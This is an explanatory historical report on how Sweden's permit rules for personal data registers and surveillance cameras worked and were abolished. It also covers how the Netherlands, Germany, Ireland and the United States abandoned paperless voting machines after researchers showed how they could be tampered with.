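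The Board also argued that computer terminals and personal computers would become as common at work as telephones during the 1990s, and that protection would then have to rest mainly on something other than examining every planned register in advance. In 1973 an organisation normally needed a large machine and specialist staff to keep a register. This gave the Board a *control point*, a place where only a few people must act, so an authority can enforce a rule there. Once every office worker had a computer, anyone with a list of names could create a register in an afternoon.

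The Board's claim that permits did not do much good calls for a little caution, because the Board was complaining about its workload and had an interest in dropping them. But it was also proposing to give up a power, which authorities seldom do willingly, and that makes the claim more credible. Most of the organisations that the government consulted accepted the main points and thought that moving staff from permits to inspections and information would improve privacy.

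In May 1989 the government appointed an inquiry, Datalagsutredningen, to review the whole act. The inquiry began work that November, and in September 1990 it proposed replacing all permits with *supervision*, or checking afterwards whether registers follow general rules. The Board would write detailed rules for particular industries, and owners would have to notify it of the more sensitive registers and of those that no rules covered. The inquiry called the existing procedure for permits and licences formulaic in many cases. It wanted the Board to inspect more and to keep its power to forbid a register if nothing else would protect people.

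The inquiry's final report, in February 1993, kept the same approach. When the government asked for comments, a clear majority favoured abolishing permits, according to Datalagskommittén. But most of those who commented on the proposed duty to notify opposed it. They feared that it might repeat the problem with permits on a smaller scale, taking a great deal of staff time without giving the Board a good basis for deciding what to inspect.

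Others worried about the register owners. An owner with a permit knew that an authority had examined and approved the register. Under the proposed law, owners would sometimes have to weigh their own interests against those of the people registered, and they could be punished for getting it wrong. Several of the organisations consulted thought this unsatisfactory, and many said that supervision would work only if the rules were clear enough for anyone to understand. Prior approval gives certainty to careful people as well as catching careless ones, which is probably the best argument for it in ordinary cases.

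The government put off a new act until the European Community had agreed on a directive about personal data, but in 1994 parliament made some changes it considered urgent, which took effect on 1 January 1995. A constitutional amendment made it possible for the Board to issue general rules for registers that were common in a particular industry or activity, and owners who followed those rules no longer needed a permit. The rules were to be fairly detailed and similar in substance to the permits they replaced. The Board had been applying standard rules to individual owners since the 1970s, so the main change was that they no longer had to apply. This time the government also rejected the idea of making these owners notify the Board.

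By early 1997 the Board had issued eight sets of rules covering, among other things, parish registers, direct-mail registers, lawyers' case registers, and some registers kept by insurance companies and municipalities. Much of the material that had previously required an individual decision was this ordinary.

Parliament also weakened a control on the state to reduce the Board's workload. From 1995, neither parliament nor the government had to ask for the Board's opinion before creating a register. This change affected the state's own registers, which had caused much of the alarm in 1970. The government argued that the Board would still have its say, because it usually took part in preparing such registers and the constitution already required the government to consult authorities where necessary. The same package also strengthened the Board by letting it threaten owners with a fine if they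 ignored its orders to change or close a register.

### Messages, manuscripts and council minutes

More staff would not have solved every problem. The act was designed for registers with a definite purpose and a known list of contents, which the Board could examine before anyone entered a name. This made sense for a payroll or a list of patients, but much less once people began to use computers for writing.

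In 1978 Jacob Palme, a Swedish computer scientist, applied for permission to run an electronic bulletin board where people could leave each other messages on any subject. Palme recalls in *The Swedish Personal Register Law* (1999) that the Board refused. After talks with its officials, he applied again and promised to keep out messages with sensitive information and to delete everything after two years. The Board then gave him permission, but he kept neither promise. People discussed politics and religion on the system, old messages stayed on it, and the Board did nothing.

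Palme had criticised the law since the 1970s, and his accounts differ on some points. In *Critical Review of the Swedish Data Act*, Palme (1998) wrote that the Board had ordered him to shut the system down, which would mean it was already running. A year later he described only a refused application. In both accounts, the Board first said no and later allowed the system on condition that it contained no political or religious discussion.

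Good evidence from the time supports that part of the story. In *Motion 1978/79:2611*, his parliamentary response to the government's bill to amend the act, Olle Wästberg complained that the Board had treated the contents of computer messages as personal registers in a couple of decisions, and so believed it had to lay down what the messages could contain and be used for. One organisation had to ban political and religious opinions from its messages to get its permit. This closely fits Palme's system. We have only Palme's word that he broke the conditions without any consequences, but his claim is plausible, since he was admitting to an offence and the Board had little time for inspections.

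The act itself was partly responsible for the result, so it would be unfair to blame only narrow-minded officials. A message that named a politician and criticised his opinions seemed to fall under both the act's broad definition of a register and its strict rule on political views. The Board could not know what people would write, so it could either refuse a permit or forbid whole subjects. Yet the Swedish constitution gives special protection to communication on politics and religion, as Palme kept pointing out.

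The same difficulty arose with books. A journalist asked the Board for permission to write one with a word processor, because the text would contain sensitive information about people, and the Board refused. On 14 April 1994 the government overturned the decision and ruled that the journalist did not need a permit, which goes further than Palme's summary that it said yes on appeal. The second volume of the 1997 committee's report, SOU's *Integritet Offentlighet Informationsteknik* (1997), describes the case. Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, forbids authorities from hindering the printing of a text in advance. That protection covered a computer file used directly as a tool for producing a book.

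The committee concluded that the Data Act's drafters had probably not noticed this conflict in 1973, when hardly anyone used a computer to write a book. As journalists began writing books on computers, the permit rule came to apply to them, although they had never needed permission to write the same books on typewriters.

Newspapers had run into the problem a few years earlier with their archives of published articles. One company, Pressens Bild, wanted a database in which journalists could search the full text of old articles for any word, including a person's name. The Board gave it a permit but ruled that information about crimes and suspected crimes must not be searchable after five years, except by date of publication. The company appealed, and the government removed the condition.

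The government agreed with the Board that the database was a personal register and could threaten people's privacy. A reader of a paper archive might need days to collect every report of someone's old convictions, while a computer could do it in seconds. But the condition would also have stopped journalists from searching for political leaders or historical figures whom an article had mentioned in connection with a crime. The government considered limiting searches to public figures but decided that this would be too difficult in practice.

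The government exempted only some of the files that a newspaper might someday use. In June 1994 it ruled that a picture bank in Kiruna still needed a permit, because the company stored photographs for sale and did not use them in publications of its own. In September it ruled that the archive of TT, Sweden's national news agency, did not need one. TT had only asked for a change to a rule about deleting old reports, but the government concluded that the Board should never have considered a permit for the archive.

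These decisions drew a reasonable line, but it took years of appeals, and they helped only those who had applied. By 1997 the committee considered the idea of a register outdated, a leftover from the days of large central computers. Every journalist now had a personal computer full of searchable notes, often collected before it was clear what article they would be used for. A permit had to state the purpose of a collection, which journalists could hardly do truthfully for notes like these.

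Local councils had a similar problem when they began to publish their documents on the internet. *Pinning down privacy in Swedish data collection law* (Oram, 1998) retells the journalist Christoph Andersson's report about Gällivare, a sparsely populated municipality in the far north. The council put documents online about matters such as scholarships and drains, which people living far from the town hall would otherwise have had trouble seeing. A prosecutor brought a charge under the 1973 act. In his view, the council could report that people had discussed the drains, but it could name only public officials, not the citizens who took part. The eventual compromise allowed the council to name citizens who had agreed to it.

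The prosecutor's argument was reasonable, though it looks absurd when applied to drains. Anyone could already read the minutes at the town hall, but few people would travel there to look up a neighbour, and the internet made it easy to do so from anywhere. Critics had made the same argument in 1970 about computers and paper files. In this case, however, the council wanted to inform the public and was not trying to compile information about any individual. In 1996 the Board issued general rules for registers of municipal and county council minutes, and councils that followed them no longer needed individual permits.

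Gällivare also shows that the authorities sometimes enforced the act. Palme never denied this, but he complained that the Board usually restricted people who asked for permission and left alone those who didn't. He remarked that "very few people were silly enough to ask for permission". In 1998 he guessed that more than 99 per cent of the internet documents that needed a permit under the act lacked one.

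That figure is an estimate by Palme, an opponent of the law, who read the permit requirement very broadly and counted almost any text that mentioned someone. He considered even an email between two people a register of both of them, and sending it moved data from one register to another, which also required permission. Nobody had intended this in 1973, and most of those documents harmed no one. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many hospitals or credit agencies kept sensitive registers without a permit. But Palme was surely right that the permit rule no longer fit everyday writing, since strict enforcement would have made much of the Swedish internet illegal.

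### Registers that the permits did change

The best defence of the permits is that they were never really meant for ordinary messages. On this view, it doesn't matter much that millions of harmless texts went without permits, as long as the Board examined the large registers that could do serious damage. There is some good evidence that permits did affect such registers, much of it from Datalagsutredningen's survey of the media.

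Swedish public radio wanted to keep a computerised archive of its news broadcasts and add about 60,000 pieces of information about people to it every year. The Board granted a permit in December 1986 and required the company to delete information more than two years old. The Chancellor of Justice appealed because he thought that people also needed to know about the archive. The Board then ordered the company to describe the archive on air once a year, next to the news programme likely to have the most listeners that day. The company appealed, and in June 1988 the government settled on a yearly announcement in any national medium, which had to mention that the archive could contain sensitive information.

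If prior approval had not been required, the company probably would not have told the public anything like this. But settling the conditions for a single register took four decisions over eighteen months, two by the Board and two by the government. The authorities could give this much attention to a few important cases, but not to tens of thousands of register owners.

Permits also helped to create general standards. In 1991 Datalagsutredningen proposed that researchers should normally need people's informed consent to register them, with exceptions for cases such as people too ill to be informed in the usual way. These exceptions largely followed how the Board already decided research permits. By examining real projects one at a time, the Board had worked out which exceptions researchers needed, and lawmakers could use the results. Case-by-case decisions have this advantage when a technology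 is new, but it shrinks as the cases start to repeat.

None of this shows how well the Board controlled sensitive registers in general. Public radio and the newspapers were large, well-known organisations with lawyers, and they applied for permits and obeyed the conditions or appealed. An organisation that wanted to hide a register had less reason to apply, and as inspections became rarer the Board was less likely to find it. Counting refusals would not settle the question either. There could be few refusals because the Board approved nearly everything. But permits could also have had a large effect with few refusals, since some applicants presumably left out information they expected the Board to object to, and others never applied because they expected a refusal.

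The clearest case of a permit stopping a register, though minor, involved public radio. In 1986 the Board allowed it to keep a computerised list of people whom its reporters could ring for interviews or background information. The Chancellor of Justice appealed because some of those people might not want the calls. In December 1988 the Board told the radio company to send everyone on the list a yearly copy of their entry and tell them they could ask to be removed. The company decided that this was too much trouble and gave up the register. Meanwhile, most newspaper journalists had got their own personal computers, and Datalagsutredningen assumed that some were using them to keep simple lists of possible sources.

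## How the permits were abolished and what replaced them

Sweden abolished its permits for personal registers on 24 October 1998, when the Personal Data Act replaced the Data Act of 1973. Swedish officials had wanted to drop the permits for a decade, but the European Union, which Sweden had joined in 1995, determined the timing and much of the content of the new law. The EU wanted a common level of privacy protection so that personal data could move freely between member states. Its directive required rules for almost everything people did with such data on a computer, while most Swedish critics of the Data Act wanted fewer rules for ordinary use. The new act therefore had fewer requirements that people had to meet before using personal data, but it regulated far more of what they then did with it.

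### From the directive to the new act

In June 1995, the government appointed a committee to draft the law, although the EU had not yet formally adopted the directive (Öman, *Implementing Data Protection in Law*, 2004). In its instructions to the committee (Regeringen, *Utredningsdirektiven*, 1997), the government called the Data Act outdated in both content and legal form. It asked for a law that did not depend on any particular technology and would not hold back new ones. The EU adopted the directive on 24 October 1995 and gave member states three years to comply. The committee reported in 1997, the government presented its bill that December, and the act took effect on the day of the deadline, 24 October 1998. The old rules still applied to existing registers until 2001, when the remaining permits became invalid.

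In the bill, Regeringen's *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), the government cited an estimate that owners reported only about 10 per cent of the registers that needed a licence. Those who reported were presumably also the best at following the other rules, so the Data Inspection Board knew most about the owners it least needed to inspect. The government thought privacy depended on what owners did with the data, not on whether they sent in papers. The estimate is rough, and the government was arguing for abolition, but the figure still implies that most owners ignored the law. Unlike Jacob Palme's guess about internet documents, it concerns the ordinary registers the law was written for.

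The new act differed from the old one in more than the permits.

| | Data Act in its last years | Personal Data Act of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computerised personal registers | All computerised handling of personal data, plus searchable paper files |
| Before starting | A licence, and for some registers a permit | Notification, with many exemptions |
| Informing people | Mainly when they asked | When collecting the data, and when they asked |
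| Maximum penalty | One year in prison | Two years in prison |

The manufacturer in the earlier example wanted to record its employees' sick leave. By 1997 the old act already let employers record the dates for payroll without a permit, but not the diagnoses. Under the new act, the firm could start recording without the Board's approval. It needed the employees' consent or one of six other grounds, such as a contract or a legal duty, and it could not keep the data longer than necessary. Because diagnoses were sensitive, it could record them only under narrower exceptions, for example with explicit consent or to meet its duties under employment law. The firm had to decide for itself whether it met these conditions, and it was liable if it was wrong.

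The Board could then check, as it had the right to see the data and enter the premises. If an owner obstructed the Board, it could forbid him, under threat of a fine, to do anything with the data except store them. It could also ask a court to have unlawfully handled data erased. One appeal court thought these powers too weak, because the Board couldn't force its way in. The government replied that people now handled personal data at home and on computers they carried with them, so a search with police help might intrude on privacy more than the offence did.

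The directive required owners to notify the authority of all computerised handling, a requirement that most of those consulted in Sweden had opposed a few years earlier. The government decided to use every available exemption. For instance, an organisation could be exempted by appointing a representative to check its handling of data independently and report violations to the Board if the organisation failed to correct them. Some of those consulted worried that an employee would hesitate to report an employer. The government could require three weeks' notice of handling that carried special risks, so that the Board could examine it first.

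Sweden had not wanted the act to cover so much. Nearly all the organisations that commented on the question preferred a law against the misuse of personal data to one that regulated all handling, but only the law faculty at Stockholm University thought the directive allowed a misuse law. The government admitted that its own proposal did not seem very modern, since much everyday use was harmless, and it promised to work for a change in the EU. It did see one advantage in covering paper files, since nobody would have a reason to stick to an old technology to escape the rules.

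### Protest, a parish website and the misuse rule

Only the small Liberal party and a few members of other parties voted against the act, but a heated public debate followed. According to Palme, the act taken literally made it illegal to criticise a named politician online without his consent, or to publish a scientific paper online with a reference list unless everyone on it had agreed. Journalists, authors and artists were exempt, which led critics to ask why freedom of speech should depend on a person's occupation. Many internet services carried on as before and waited to see whether anyone would be prosecuted. The Board said it would interpret the act strictly but might not have time to pursue harmless cases, such as a web page naming Nobel prize winners.

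In November 1999 parliament removed the punishment for minor violations of the act, though violators could still have to pay damages. It also eased the rules for sending personal data outside Europe if the recipient protected the data reasonably well. The amendment did not narrow the act's coverage.

By then, prosecutors had brought a case against Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare young people for confirmation in a Swedish parish. In late 1998 she had made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, describing their jobs and hobbies and mentioning that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. She removed the pages when she learned that some colleagues objected, but a district court fined her 4,000 kronor for offences including failing to notify the Board and handling sensitive data without permission.

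Lindqvist appealed, and the Swedish appeal court put questions to the European Court of Justice. In November 2003 that court ruled that naming people on a web page was computerised handling of personal data, that the foot injury was information about health, and that publishing a page open to everyone was not a private activity. It rejected the idea that putting a page online amounted to sending data to every country where someone could read it. It also told national courts to weigh privacy against freedom of expression and keep penalties proportionate. After the judgment, it was no longer plausible to argue, as some Swedish critics had, that the directive was meant only for structured collections of data and not for ordinary publication.

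Sweden partly got around the problem in 2007 by adding a section to the act that regulated everyday text according to whether it did harm. CIPIL's *Data Protection Laws and Freedom of Expression*, an overview from a Cambridge research centre, explains that the section covered personal data that had not been structured for easier searching or compiling. People could handle such data without following the detailed rules as long as they did not violate anyone's privacy. This was the misuse model that most of those consulted in 1997 had wanted, though the full rules still applied to databases. The section also brought back something like the old distinction between registers and other text, which the government had called outdated ten years earlier.

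The misuse rule ended in May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced both the directive and the Swedish act. As a regulation, the GDPR applied directly in every member state, and it made no such exception for everyday text. Sweden kept its exemption for journalism, art and literature and extended it to academic writing. The GDPR also abolished the general duty to notify the authority. Organisations now had to keep their own records, assess risky projects in advance and consult the authority if a high risk remained.

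The Board still struggled with its workload after the permits ended. In 2018 it received a record number of cases, and most of its employees had only just joined, according to its annual report (Datainspektionen, *Årsredovisning 2018*). Supervision can also overwhelm an authority, but people can still start harmless registers while it works through a backlog of complaints.

### Surveillance cameras and drones

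Sweden had a second permit system, for surveillance cameras, which lasted until 2025. It began with a 1977 law on television surveillance, when politicians regarded widespread monitoring of the public as unacceptable, according to Naarttijärvi's *The 'Ketchup Effect'* (2021). A new law in 1998 kept the basic principles but gave more weight to preventing crime. In 2013 parliament eased the rules for shops, parking garages and the underground, but cameras in places open to the public still generally required a permit (Regeringen, *En ny kameraövervakningslag*, 2013).

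In October 2016, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a camera on a drone was a surveillance camera, so anyone who pointed one at a public place needed a permit from the county administrative board. The boards in principle granted permits only for preventing crime, so a hobbyist or an estate agent had practically no chance of getting one. UAS Vision's *Swedish Drone Ban Lifted* cites an official estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 recreational drones in the country.

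The government quickly proposed an exemption, and a large majority of those it consulted supported it. From 1 August 2017, the camera law no longer applied to drones unless a public authority flew them. The restriction had lasted less than ten months. It is unclear how many owners stopped flying during that time, so the case provides little evidence about whether the authorities could have enforced the rule. But it does suggest that a permit rule is hard to keep once it affects thousands of people who have already bought the product.

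Sweden abolished permits for fixed cameras in stages. In 2018 the government concluded that the GDPR did not allow a general permit requirement, so most private businesses no longer needed a permit. Public authorities still needed one to film places open to the public, as did private organisations with public tasks, such as schools and clinics. The police became exempt in 2020. Naarttijärvi links the looser rules for the police mainly to gang violence, which let politicians present cameras as aimed at criminals in certain suburbs rather than at ordinary Swedes. Over half of the police's 350 cameras were in areas they had classified as vulnerable.

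In *Kamerabevakning i brottsbekämpning och annan offentlig verksamhet* (2025), the government proposed abolishing the remaining permits. By then, an application took about eight months on average and often up to a year, and some municipalities that thought they needed cameras had decided not to apply. The government saw this as a reason to abolish permits, but it is also good evidence that permits had held down the number of cameras. The inquiry behind the bill expected the number to rise once permits were abolished.

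The main disagreement was over who should weigh the need for a camera against people's privacy. The government stressed that the test would stay the same for these organisations, so a camera that could not have got a permit would still be illegal. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen answered that an organisation that wants a camera may give too little weight to privacy, and that this risk would outlast a transition period. The privacy authority accepted abolition but wanted a clearer analysis of the dangers. Parliament sided with the government. Since 1 April 2025, organisations that used to need permits have instead had to document their assessment and keep a list of their cameras, as IMY's *Video-surveillance* explains.

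Camera permits lasted about twice as long as register permits. A likely reason is that a fixed camera is visible and stays in one place, so an inspector can find it and a neighbour can complain about it, whereas a register can sit unnoticed on any computer.

### Where prior approval survived

Companies that sell credit reports continued to need permits under a separate law, also from 1973. As late as 2019, the Data Inspection Board (Datainspektionen) listed issuing permits among its main tasks. Prior approval is still workable for credit reporting, and suits it better than registers in general, because few companies sell credit reports and they can hardly do so in secret.

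Medical and social research even acquired a new form of prior approval. Since 2004, researchers have needed an ethics board's approval before using sensitive data about identifiable people, and since June 2008 they have needed it even if those people have consented. Stenberg (2018) complains in *Born in 1953*, a history of one long-running study, that a new research question can require a new application even if the data have not changed. The Board had judged the register under the Data Act, but an ethics board also judges the research question.

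Other European countries also moved away from broad advance control. Norway's 1978 law required permits for many registers, but a 2001 act kept them mainly for sensitive data, and the GDPR ended that system. Britain chose registration in 1984, requiring organisations to enter their use of personal data in a public register. From 2018 they only had to pay a fee. Sweden, Norway and Britain all followed the same European rules, so their changes are not three independent judgments on advance control. But Sweden's Board had asked to abandon most permits in 1988, well before the directive existed, so European law can't be the whole explanation.

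### Project Metropolitan

The best-documented case of the Data Act changing a large database is Project Metropolitan, or Metropolit in Swedish. Carl-Gunnar Janson, a sociologist at Stockholm University, followed about 15,000 people born in 1953 who grew up in the Stockholm area. His team gave them questionnaires at school, questioned many of their mothers in 1968, and added public register data on health, crime, social assistance and other matters. Many participants did not know the study was still going on. Stenberg later helped to revive the project and clearly sympathises with it, but he quotes the Board's decisions in detail.

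In June 1976 the Board let Janson keep his data but said that adding information from other authorities would "as a rule" require the consent of the people concerned. Janson took this as a firm demand. He dropped a planned interview survey about work and family, and never obtained the results of tests the subjects' fathers had taken when called up for military service. The Board explained in 1977 that it could make exceptions, and in 1979 it formally allowed him to add register data without informing everyone. Some of the research was therefore lost because of a misunderstanding, which the Board took almost three years to clear up fully.

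The Board was lenient partly because the register was supposed to be temporary. It first wanted the data anonymised in 1983, then extended the deadline several times. In December 1985 Janson asked to deposit the key, a tape linking each person's serial number to their identity number, in the National Archive. The archive supported this and described it as the Board's own proposal.

On 10 February 1986, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that 15,000 Swedes were in a secret data register. Weeks of hostile coverage followed, and about 4,000 people asked to see their entries. On 5 March the Board refused to let the archive have the key and ordered the project to anonymise the data by 30 May. The permit gave the Board the power to do this, and the Board had planned for years to end the register. But the newspapers probably influenced its decision to keep the key from the archive.

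Destroying the key stopped researchers from adding new information for almost two decades. In 2003 Stenberg and his colleague Denny Vågerö obtained ethical approval to match the anonymous data with a second anonymous database, using census details such as the number of flats in a person's building and the parents' occupations. They matched 96 per cent of the original group without learning anyone's name. A later match, described in *Is there a peer status gradient in mortality?*, connected 14,608 of the 15,117 people with a dataset covering about 2.4 million. The 1986 order still protected people's names, but it no longer kept the old data separate from newer records.

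### Did the Data Act reduce the use of registers?

The Data Act did not reduce the number of registers, as the growth in licences during the 1980s shows. Registers were useful to their owners throughout and had become common by the end, so the case eventually met the first two conditions for a reversal. It did not meet the third, a lasting fall in use, because use never fell. Growth might have been faster without the act, but a large effect is unlikely because owners reported only an estimated tenth of their registers.

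The act had more influence on what registers contained. Metropolitan lost a survey and a set of test results, and public radio also had to accept conditions. Such conditions seem to have mattered more than refusals. The journalist who asked to write a book on a computer, for example, had already published it when the Board refused. But the act probably had much less effect on register owners who never applied.

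The effect on linking was even weaker. The Board delayed some links and ended others, but the government and parliament could create large registers without its permission, and the personal identity number remained. Metropolitan's records later became part of research datasets far larger than the one that had caused the scandal.

The Data Act was therefore a fairly weak restriction on ordinary registers. Judging its effect on sensitive registers more firmly would require yearly figures for refusals and withdrawn applications, and a sample of applications to compare with the permits the Board granted. It would also help to know whether owners began recording details their permits had forbidden once those permits lapsed in 2001. Denmark would be a natural comparison, because its committee preferred notification to permits for public registers. If Danish hospitals and welfare offices recorded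 much the same things about people as Swedish ones did, the permits probably achieved little that general rules could not have.

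## Voting machines withdrawn in favour of paper

In early 2006 almost everyone in the Netherlands voted on an electronic machine, but by the summer of 2008 the country had gone back to paper because the authorities had withdrawn their approval of the machines. Sweden's permits, by contrast, never reduced the number of registers. Germany and Ireland gave up the same make of machine soon after the Netherlands did, though few people there had voted on it. The United States has abandoned a similar kind of machine much more slowly.

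### The Dutch machines

Dutch law allowed voting machines from 1965, and the government promoted electronic ones from 1994. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) reports that local authorities liked the machines because results came quickly and fewer polling stations were needed. By 2006 about 90 per cent of voters used a model from the Dutch company Nedap. Most of the others, including voters in Amsterdam, used a touchscreen machine from Sdu, the former state press.

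Neither machine made a paper record of each vote, so a recount could only mean reading the same memory again. Every model needed official approval under rules from 1997. Those rules covered power cuts and broken parts at length but hardly mentioned fraud, and they didn't require any way to recount votes. The institute that tested the machines kept its reports secret.

In June 2006 Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known Dutch hacker, founded a campaign called "We don't trust voting computers". The group borrowed one Nedap machine from a municipality and bought two from another. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe about a month of work on the machines in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*. The same key opened all 8,000 Dutch machines, and the group ordered a hundred copies for less than two euros each. Anyone with a few minutes alone with a machine could replace the two chips that held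 its program. Jan Groenendaal, whose company sold the machine, had responded to the claim that it could play chess by writing that he would like to see it. The group then programmed it to play chess, though it did not play very well.

They also wrote a program that falsified results. It held votes back during the day and determined whether to alter them only when officials closed the poll, so it could give correct results when it detected what looked like a test. A third demonstration required no tampering. The group could use a radio receiver several metres away to pick up signals from the display and learn something about how a person was voting. One party's name contained an accented letter that changed the display's refresh rate, which revealed when someone was voting for that party.

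The group showed its results on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election. On the programme, its experts replaced a chip in under five minutes and changed the outcome of a mock election, according to *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, a case study by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic elections abroad. Researchers at Princeton had just found very similar faults in machines made by the American company Diebold. Princeton CITP's *Dutch E-Voting System Has Problems Similar to Diebold's* (2006) noted that the Dutch machine's password was the Dutch word for "secret" and the Diebold machine's was 1111.

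The government first tried to repair the machines. It replaced the chips with ones that could not be reprogrammed, put seals on the machines and asked the intelligence service to investigate the radio signals they emitted. The service found that Sdu's machine leaked much more than Nedap's, and that someone outside the polling station might be able to reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended Sdu's certificate. Some districts borrowed spare Nedap machines, while others used paper. Sdu later went to court to demand a new test, which its machines also failed.

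Jacobs and Pieters note that the campaigners mainly objected that nobody could verify the count, but the minister suspended the machines because they might reveal people's votes. This probably made the decision easier, because the law plainly required a secret ballot and engineers could measure a radio leak, whereas the rules barely covered verification.

Two official commissions then examined the system. The first reported in April 2007 that the government had too little expertise of its own, depended on outside companies and had ignored earlier warnings. The second, the Election Process Advisory Commission, published *Voting with confidence* (2007) on 27 September. It recommended a machine that would only print the voter's choice. The voter would check the paper and put it in a ballot box, and a second machine would count the papers. The same day, the state secretary for the interior announced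 that the government would withdraw the 1997 rules.

On 1 October, in a case the campaigners had brought in March, a district court annulled the approval of the Nedap machines, which left the country without an approved voting machine. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) places the court in Amsterdam, but EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007), a digital rights network's report from that October, places it in Alkmaar.

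The Dutch went back to counting paper ballots by hand partly because the recommended replacement for the voting machines, a printer, was impractical. Engineers built a prototype with a metal shield to stop radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms, and thousands of printers would have had to be tested one by one. In May 2008 the government settled on paper ballots for the near future. It still wanted poll workers to count the votes by entering them into a machine, but parliament refused.

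### Germany's constitutional ruling

About two million Germans, roughly 3 per cent of the electorate, were eligible to vote on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. The machines were in 39 voting districts, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009). Two voters challenged the use of the machines, and on 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) starts from the idea that elections must be public. Citizens hand over power when they vote, so they must be able to see for themselves that the handover was correct. The court concluded that any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably, without expert knowledge. An on-screen message confirming that a vote was registered isn't enough, because it doesn't show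 which vote the machine stored. A printout of the totals isn't enough either, because it comes from the same calculation that the citizen wants to check.

The ruling did not depend on proof that anyone had cheated. The judges reasoned that falsifying a paper election requires interfering with many ballots, at a high risk of discovery, while one change to a program can affect every machine that uses it.

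The interior ministry mainly argued that official experts had tested the machines and that officials kept them secure. The court replied that these precautions could not make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. Testing takes place long before the election, and only specialists can judge it. For the same reason, the court thought that publishing the test reports or even the program would add little.

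The court also considered the machines' benefits. They prevented some accidental invalid votes and counting errors, but a machine that also produced a paper record could do the same. As for speed, the constitution doesn't entitle anyone to a result shortly after the polls close, and German officials could usually announce a preliminary one within hours without the machines.

Citizens can check a paper election together, even though nobody can watch more than one polling station. Many people can each watch one and compare what they saw with the published totals. Adding observers doesn't help with a voting machine, because none of them can see what happens inside it.

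The court struck down the regulation under which the ministry had approved the voting machines, but it did not order a new election or ban all voting machines. It explicitly left open the use of machines that print a vote for the voter to check, or that scan a marked ballot. Germany has nevertheless held its federal elections on paper ever since. It had used so few machines that this hardly counts as reversing a widespread technology, but the ruling is the clearest statement of why a society might give up a technology that appears to work.

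### Ireland's unused machines

Ireland bought about 7,500 Nedap machines and never used most of them. It tried the system in only three constituencies at the 2002 general election, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The government then bought enough equipment for the whole country. After public criticism, it set up a commission, which in 2006 recommended against using the machines without changes to their hardware and software.

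By May 2009 the project had cost €54.4 million, including €41 million for the machines and about €3 million for storage, according to *Termination of Major ICT Projects*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor. In one area, officials had leased storage space until 2029. The government considered modifying the machines and adding a paper record, but in April 2009 it decided to end the project, mainly to avoid spending more. A recycling firm eventually paid €70,267 for all the machines, according to The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped*. That is about €9 per machine, compared with an original price of nearly €5,500 each.

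Ireland doesn't meet the first condition for a reversal because its voting machines were not widely used, so the case belongs with non-development. But it shows that a government can sometimes stop a project after spending money on it. It also helped the Dutch campaign. In 2004, an Irish commission described an attack in which the machines' chips are replaced, two years before Gonggrijp's group carried it out. When members of the Dutch parliament asked about this at the time, the minister answered that the Irish findings didn't apply to the Netherlands.

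### The slow American retreat

American counties bought many electronic voting machines after the presidential election of 2000, when faulty punch cards in Florida left the result in dispute for weeks. By October 2006, 66 million registered voters lived in places that used them, according to Election Data Services' *Almost 55 Million, or One-Third of the Nation's Voters* (2006). The machines' share peaked that year. Mark (2008) reported in *Optical Scanners Winning War of Voting Machines* that it then fell for the first time in nearly three decades, because counties were switching to paper ballots that voters marked and a scanner counted.

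These early figures include electronic machines that printed a record for the voter to check. In 2008 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission found 218,370 machines without such a record and 81,088 with one. If every machine served the same number of people, about 24 per cent of registered voters lived in places with paperless machines that year. So the share at its peak, around 2006, was probably between a quarter and just over a third of voters.

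The table's figures for later years are direct estimates from Verified Voting, a non-profit group that tracks election equipment. They come from Marketplace's *Voting precincts are steadily moving away from paperless machines* (2024) and the group's own *Election Technology and Practices That Maximize Participation, Accessibility, and Verifiability*.

| Election | Registered voters in places using the machines | Machines counted |
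|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.6 per cent | All electronic machines |
| 2008 | 32.6 per cent | All electronic machines |
| 2016 | about 22 per cent | Paperless only |
| 2020 | 9 per cent | Paperless only |
| 2024 | 1.4 per cent | Paperless only |

Louisiana was the only state still using paperless machines everywhere on election day at the November 2026 midterms, according to Gibson's *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026). The state has little more than 1 per cent of the American population, but Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimated before the election that 96 per cent of voters would have a paper trail, which seems to leave 4 per cent without one. Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'* gives the same 96 per cent for voters who use paper ballots, so the estimate may leave out electronic machines that print a record.

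If my rough figure for 2008 is close, the paperless share hardly changed over the next eight years, although researchers had exposed the machines' faults by 2006. It fell sharply after 2016. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes much of the drop to federal money. Fears of attacks on elections led Congress to give the states $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020, so counties could finally afford to replace old equipment.

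The United States has nearly got rid of paperless voting, but many of the places that gave it up still use computers to mark ballots. In places with about 23 per cent of registered voters, everyone who votes in person uses a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot. These devices help people who can't mark a ballot by hand, but Gibson cites studies showing that voters often miss mistakes on the printout.

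### Why the Dutch could do it quickly

A Dutch voting machine was legal only if its model had a certificate, so withdrawing a few certificates was enough to stop thousands of machines. Sweden's Data Inspection Board, by contrast, would have had to find each register. No Dutch polling station could keep using a machine secretly. The buyers were public bodies that had to follow election law, so in practice the state was the only customer.

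Paper was also available as a substitute. It was slower to count, but everyone knew how to use it, and some districts switched with three weeks' notice in 2006. The fault was also easy to explain on television, because viewers didn't need to understand the software to see that replacing a chip had changed the winner.

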